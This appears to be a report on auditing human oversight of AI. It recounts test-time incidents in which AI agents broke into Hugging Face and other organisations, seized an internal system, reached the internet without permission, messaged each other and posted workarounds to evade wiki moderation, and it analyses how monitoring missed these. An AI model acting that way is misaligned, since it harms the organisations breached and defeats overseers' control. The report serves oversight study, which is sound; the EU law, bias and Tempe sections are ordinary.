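Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. It uses a language model to separate security signals from routine activity, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in, according to SecurityBrief UK. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but did not identify whose it was. OpenAI read the news and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, after an alert about other activity on its own network, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

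OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the right test but advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, so they took it offline and changed the controls. The tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having both missed signs and failed to act on them.

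The second failing matters more for planning oversight. On 27 June the monitoring worked and people looked at the right activity, but they reached the wrong conclusion. More reviewers would have helped only if they had judged it differently. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Like the engineers who studied the shuttle's foam, the responders fixed the immediate damage and let the next run go ahead.

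Anthropic's case has a different explanation. The breaches went unnoticed in its records for up to 16 weeks, but once staff started looking on 23 July, they found all three by the next day. The records were complete and the search was quick, so the delay came from staff having no reason to search. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the tests as they ran, or reading their logs more thoroughly afterwards, would have helped.

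OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, and OpenAI began the wider review that found the Medicare case. Hugging Face's post on 16 July had already helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work. This is close to the best available evidence for incident reporting, because each company found failures in its own records after hearing about another's. But the searches weren't exhaustive, since Anthropic didn't find a similar January incident until August.

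### From knowing to telling

The Medicare case shows how much time can pass after a developer discovers an incident. The public didn't know for 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to notify the government agency. The agency took one day to read the message, and the announcement came 13 days later. OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If a 15-day reporting rule had covered the incident, the company would have missed the deadline by two weeks.

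OpenAI emailed the warning to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, provides for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A company that expects outsiders to report failures needs someone to read the reports promptly and a way to pick out a message like this.

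First reports can also be wrong. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials such as passwords. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI still maintains that no individual patient records were involved. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

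The organisations whose systems were accessed mostly didn't notice. Services Australia had not detected the access in June, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected theirs. Hugging Face, which did notice, is a technology company with automated detection. An overseer who waits for victims to complain will therefore miss many incidents, even break-ins, which are easier to notice than a deleted complaint.

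### Why the known cases are not typical

These delays don't show how long detection usually takes, because a breach is recorded only once someone finds it, so the slowest cases are missing. Suppose ten breaches happen in June, and five are found after 60 days and five after a year. In October, the known cases will have an average delay of 60 days, although the true average is more than 200. Press interest may instead bias the recorded average upward, because a breach that stays hidden for three months makes a better story than one that staff stop in ten minutes.

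OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusually well equipped to oversee AI systems. They keep detailed records of training and testing, have security staff on call, and can use their own models to search, as in OpenAI's review of billions of runs. A company that rents agents may keep only partial logs, and only for a few weeks. If OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to discover failures, others probably take longer or never find out, though none of the three cases tests this directly.

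All three cases also happened in training or testing, which accounts for only 2% of the incidents in MIT's tracker. Testers had switched off or left out safeguards that customers' versions have, so the same breaches might be less likely in ordinary use. All three were break-ins at identifiable organisations, which are easier to recognise as failures than a refund paid to the wrong person.

What the public knows about these failures also depends on what investigators were allowed to examine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse its agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the intrusion but not the signs in May and June.

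People outside OpenAI have since found activity that the company had not disclosed. A separate Fortune article (2026) describes researchers who found agents exchanging messages on an old German wiki and posting a workaround when its moderators began deleting their pages. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that the company had found out and intervened, which would mean that it knew before the public did. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* relays a Reuters report that six sets of investigators found more than ten such sites. The agents were getting round restrictions on posting to the web, though none of this amounted to hacking. The activity on the wiki was relatively easy to trace because roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

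## Judging whether human oversight works

Companies often tell an auditor, regulator or board member only that a human is in the loop. That could describe a reviewer who has six minutes for each alert and can stop the agent, or one who has nine seconds and can't stop it. The European Union has gone furthest in writing a legal standard that separates the two.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, between providers and deployers. Providers develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers use it in their work.

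Providers have to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
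- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign human overseers who have the competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short. Anthropic took from January to August to find one of its own incidents, and a company that kept its logs for only six months might have deleted the relevant ones by then.

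Neither article sets a maximum workload, a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could argue that someone with 50,000 cases a day lacks the necessary support, but would have to make that argument each time.

The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both articles, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also clarifies that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it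 changes the design significantly. An auditor in 2029 may therefore find high-risk systems in use whose providers never had to design them for oversight.

The same regulation weakened a broader training duty. Providers and deployers of any AI system must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A certificate of attendance may satisfy that rule, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer can spot a leaked address.

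### What naming automation bias achieves

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. Naming the bias makes it harder for a provider to claim that over-reliance was unforeseeable, and it gives courts a reason to hear evidence from psychologists.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers only to enable awareness of automation bias, and many causes of that bias are outside their control. A provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer decides how many cases each person gets and whether managers reward speed, and influences how tired people are. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty because Article 26 requires them to provide training and support, though that article doesn't mention automation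 bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they add a line to the manual warning that people tend to trust computers. The evidence on such warnings is discouraging. The physicians in Pakistan who followed errors planted in GPT-4o's answers had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not complied. This reading is sensible, but no court has yet had the chance to adopt it.

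Enforcement would be difficult even then. Suppose a recruiter accepts an AI system's rejection of a qualified applicant. The recruiter may have deferred to the system or made the same mistake independently, and one decision isn't enough to tell which. Establishing a bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment, and re-enacting a company's review process for a court would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely mainly on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including the time stamps on decisions. If these showed that a recruiter had approved 300 rejections four seconds apart, it would be clear that the recruiter hadn't reviewed them properly, whatever the reason.

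Providers can also avoid Article 14 by deciding that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. They make this assessment themselves before the sale, but must document it and show it to national authorities on request. The exemption relies on independent human judgement, which automation bias undermines. Regulators should ask for evidence that the human review is proper.

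Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards to require providers, and ideally deployers, to follow current research on how people work with AI. This would cover excessive distrust of AI too, since an overseer who has been warned too strongly may reject good recommendations, which can also harm the people affected.

### When a person's approval doesn't count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it already covers some decisions for which the AI Act's oversight duties have yet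 to begin.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could claim to fall outside it by adding an employee to click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. Banks made the final decision on each loan, but the court treated the score itself as an automated decision where the bank's decision depended decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the bank employee's formal power to decide otherwise doesn't change this. They conclude that a company could meet every requirement of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

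The ruling gives auditors something to test, namely whether loan officers' decisions depend on the score. A high rate of agreement with the score is weak evidence of this, because officers who judge independently would also often agree with a good score. Auditors could instead give officers pairs of fictitious applications that are identical except for the score. If the decision nearly always changes when the score does, it depends on the score, even if an officer formally makes it.

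### Should companies have to prove it first?

Ben Green (2021) doubts that better wording would fix laws like these. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials remain free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee the software effectively.

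Green argues that the evidence shows people tend to defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and often make the decision worse when they do overrule it. Working conditions add to the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises his comments to the Financial Times, in which he described overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review.

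His second and more serious criticism is that requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. An official who would hesitate to let software decide who gets a benefit may accept the same software once a caseworker has the final say. The vendor can then describe its product as only advisory, the agency can say that the caseworker makes the decision, and neither has to defend the algorithm.

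Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A private company's board could similarly refuse to approve an AI agent until the board has seen the results of a seeded test.

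This seems right for systems that can do serious harm, but one test before launch is not enough. Reviewers are fresh during a trial, and an update to the agent may introduce failures that the trial didn't include. Waiting for proof can also lead to more errors. Suppose the invented company's clerks used to mishandle 3 refunds in 10,000 and its agents mishandle 1. Keeping the clerks until someone proves that reviewers can catch the agents' mistakes would triple the errors in the meantime. But by Green's reasoning, if the company deploys the agents without that proof, it should justify them by their own error rate and stop citing the reviewers as a safeguard.

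### What imperfect oversight still provides

A reviewer who catches few failures unaided may still be useful, for example by giving people a way to contest decisions. Where a company makes automated decisions under a contract or with consent, the GDPR entitles the person affected to human intervention and a chance to challenge the outcome. Handling a complaint is much easier than watching for rare failures. A customer who writes that the agent refused a valid refund has already picked out the case and supplied evidence, and complaints are far more likely than random actions to involve a real error. A reviewer who would have missed the mistake among 720 routine items may well notice it when handling a complaint.

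This depends on people knowing there is something to contest. Article 26 will help by requiring deployers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act to tell people when a system makes or assists in decisions about them. But someone whose complaint an agent deleted as spam still won't be told.

The power to stop a system is worth having even if the person who holds it rarely detects problems. A monitor, a customer or another company may report a problem, and somebody then has to be able to switch the system off. An auditor should therefore judge an overseer's ability to stop the system separately from their ability to notice problems.

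The argument from accountability is less secure. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, defend "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons. They argue that human control makes it possible to trace responsibility for what a system does, and that if people give it up altogether, nobody can be held to account. But they also say the person in control must understand how the system reaches its decisions and have an effective way to intervene. Green could accept all of this and reply that most overseers don't meet these conditions. Naming an overseer who doesn't meet them makes it easy to find someone to blame, but that person may not be the one who could have prevented the harm.

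### Do overseers correct discrimination?

Lawmakers often rely on human oversight to catch unfair treatment, but recent experiments provide little evidence that this works. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair.

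Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who had the fair system made choices with less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Overseers who don't consider fairness part of their job are unlikely to look for violations of it.

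Wilson, Sim and colleagues found in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) that biased AI recommendations can lead people to discriminate when they otherwise would not. They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified job applicants of different races for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Some remained susceptible to the AI's bias even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

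One result offers limited support for raising awareness of bias. People who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype. But the test concerns social prejudice rather than the deference to machines that Article 14 addresses. The participants were also choosing between imaginary applicants, so their choices had no consequences.

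Older evidence from courts shows that overseers can add discrimination. Green draws on studies of American judges who received a risk score for each defendant and could overrule it. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode recommendations for lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. These overrides widened the disparity, although many policies treat the power to overrule as the safeguard.

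Even an overseer who wants to be fair may be unable to see discrimination in individual cases. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But seven places can't be divided equally, so any shortlist of seven would break it. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women applying, chance would almost never produce a gap as large as 400 men invited to 300 women.

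The auditor should therefore ask for results by group, over many decisions, for what the AI recommended, what people decided without it and what they decided with it. If people's decisions with the AI are no fairer than its recommendations, the overseers aren't correcting the system. Statistics alone can't settle whether any remaining gap between groups is unlawful.

### The death in Tempe

The best-documented case of failed oversight is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019.

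The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, then waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay because the software raised too many false alarms and might otherwise brake hard for no reason. The car neither braked nor warned the operator during the delay, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

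The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down at it. She looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. They named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

They also found that Uber had made such a failure more likely. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody else in the car to notice that she was distracted. She was also supposed to watch diagnostic messages on a screen and tag events for engineers to study. A camera recorded the operators' faces, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever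 its software was driving.

The board found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs.

Uber formally had a human in the loop with full authority to stop the system. The company's cameras had already recorded most of the evidence that this oversight was failing. An auditor could have discovered the failure before anyone died by watching a few hours of recordings.

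### Who takes the blame

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the technology. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice doing so. Much of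 the later discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

The Tempe case only partly fits the idea, because the operator had a working brake and chose to stream a show at work. But a person who is at fault can still bear more than their share of the blame. Decades of research had shown that people stop paying attention to a machine that seldom requires them to act, so Uber could have predicted that some of its operators would stop watching. The company had far more control over that risk than any one operator, but only the operator faced a criminal charge.

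Blaming the overseer also leaves the cause in place. If the invented company gives a reviewer nine seconds per action and then disciplines her for approving a leaked address, her replacement will have nine seconds too. After the crash, Uber instead put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention as they drove and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. If an auditor finds that a company's incident reports repeatedly give "human error" as the cause and retraining as the remedy, the company is probably using its reviewers as a crumple zone.

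### Evidence to ask for

None of the evidence an auditor needs is exotic, and a company that relies on human oversight should already have most of it. The reason for asking about several things at once is that weaknesses multiply. The share of harmful actions that people stop is

share that reach a reviewer × reviewer's catch rate × share of catches made in time

Suppose the invented company reports that people review every alert. Its monitor flags 89 of the day's 100 harmful actions, and reviewers recognise half of those as harmful. If reviewers are too late for a third of the ones they recognise, because the refund has left the bank or the email has gone out, they stop about 30 of the 100. About 70 harmful actions still go through, even though the company's report is true.

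The auditor can test response time separately by asking a reviewer, without warning, to stop a harmless test agent. If a refund becomes final after 60 seconds, a reviewer who opens the alert after four minutes can't stop it. The auditor can also ask what happened to the last person who stopped an agent and turned out to be wrong, because others will hesitate if that person got into trouble.

The auditor should choose at least some of the test cases and samples, because a company that selects them all can avoid its weak points without meaning to. If evidence is missing, the company has no grounds for claiming that oversight works, although the missing evidence doesn't prove that oversight has failed.

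| Evidence | What to ask for | Sign of nominal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Load per reviewer | Time per item in ordinary and peak hours, compared with a timed careful review | The company reports how many reviewers it has but not how long they spend, or time per item falls whenever volume rises |
| Catch rate on seeded failures | Results for each type of failure, with the number of cases, the false alarm rate and the date of the agent's last update | The company offers approval rates, override rates or training certificates instead |
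| Authority and time to stop | Records of real stops and unannounced drills, compared with how soon actions become irreversible | Reviewers need a manager's permission, or most actions have taken effect before anyone opens the alert |
| Findings from unflagged samples | How many actions people read, how the company chose them, what they found and how many failures could remain | Nobody reads unflagged actions, or the company treats a small clean sample as proof that there are no failures |
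| Detection delay | For each known failure, who noticed it and the dates on which it began, came to light and stopped | Outsiders find most of the failures, or the company deletes its logs sooner than it usually finds them |
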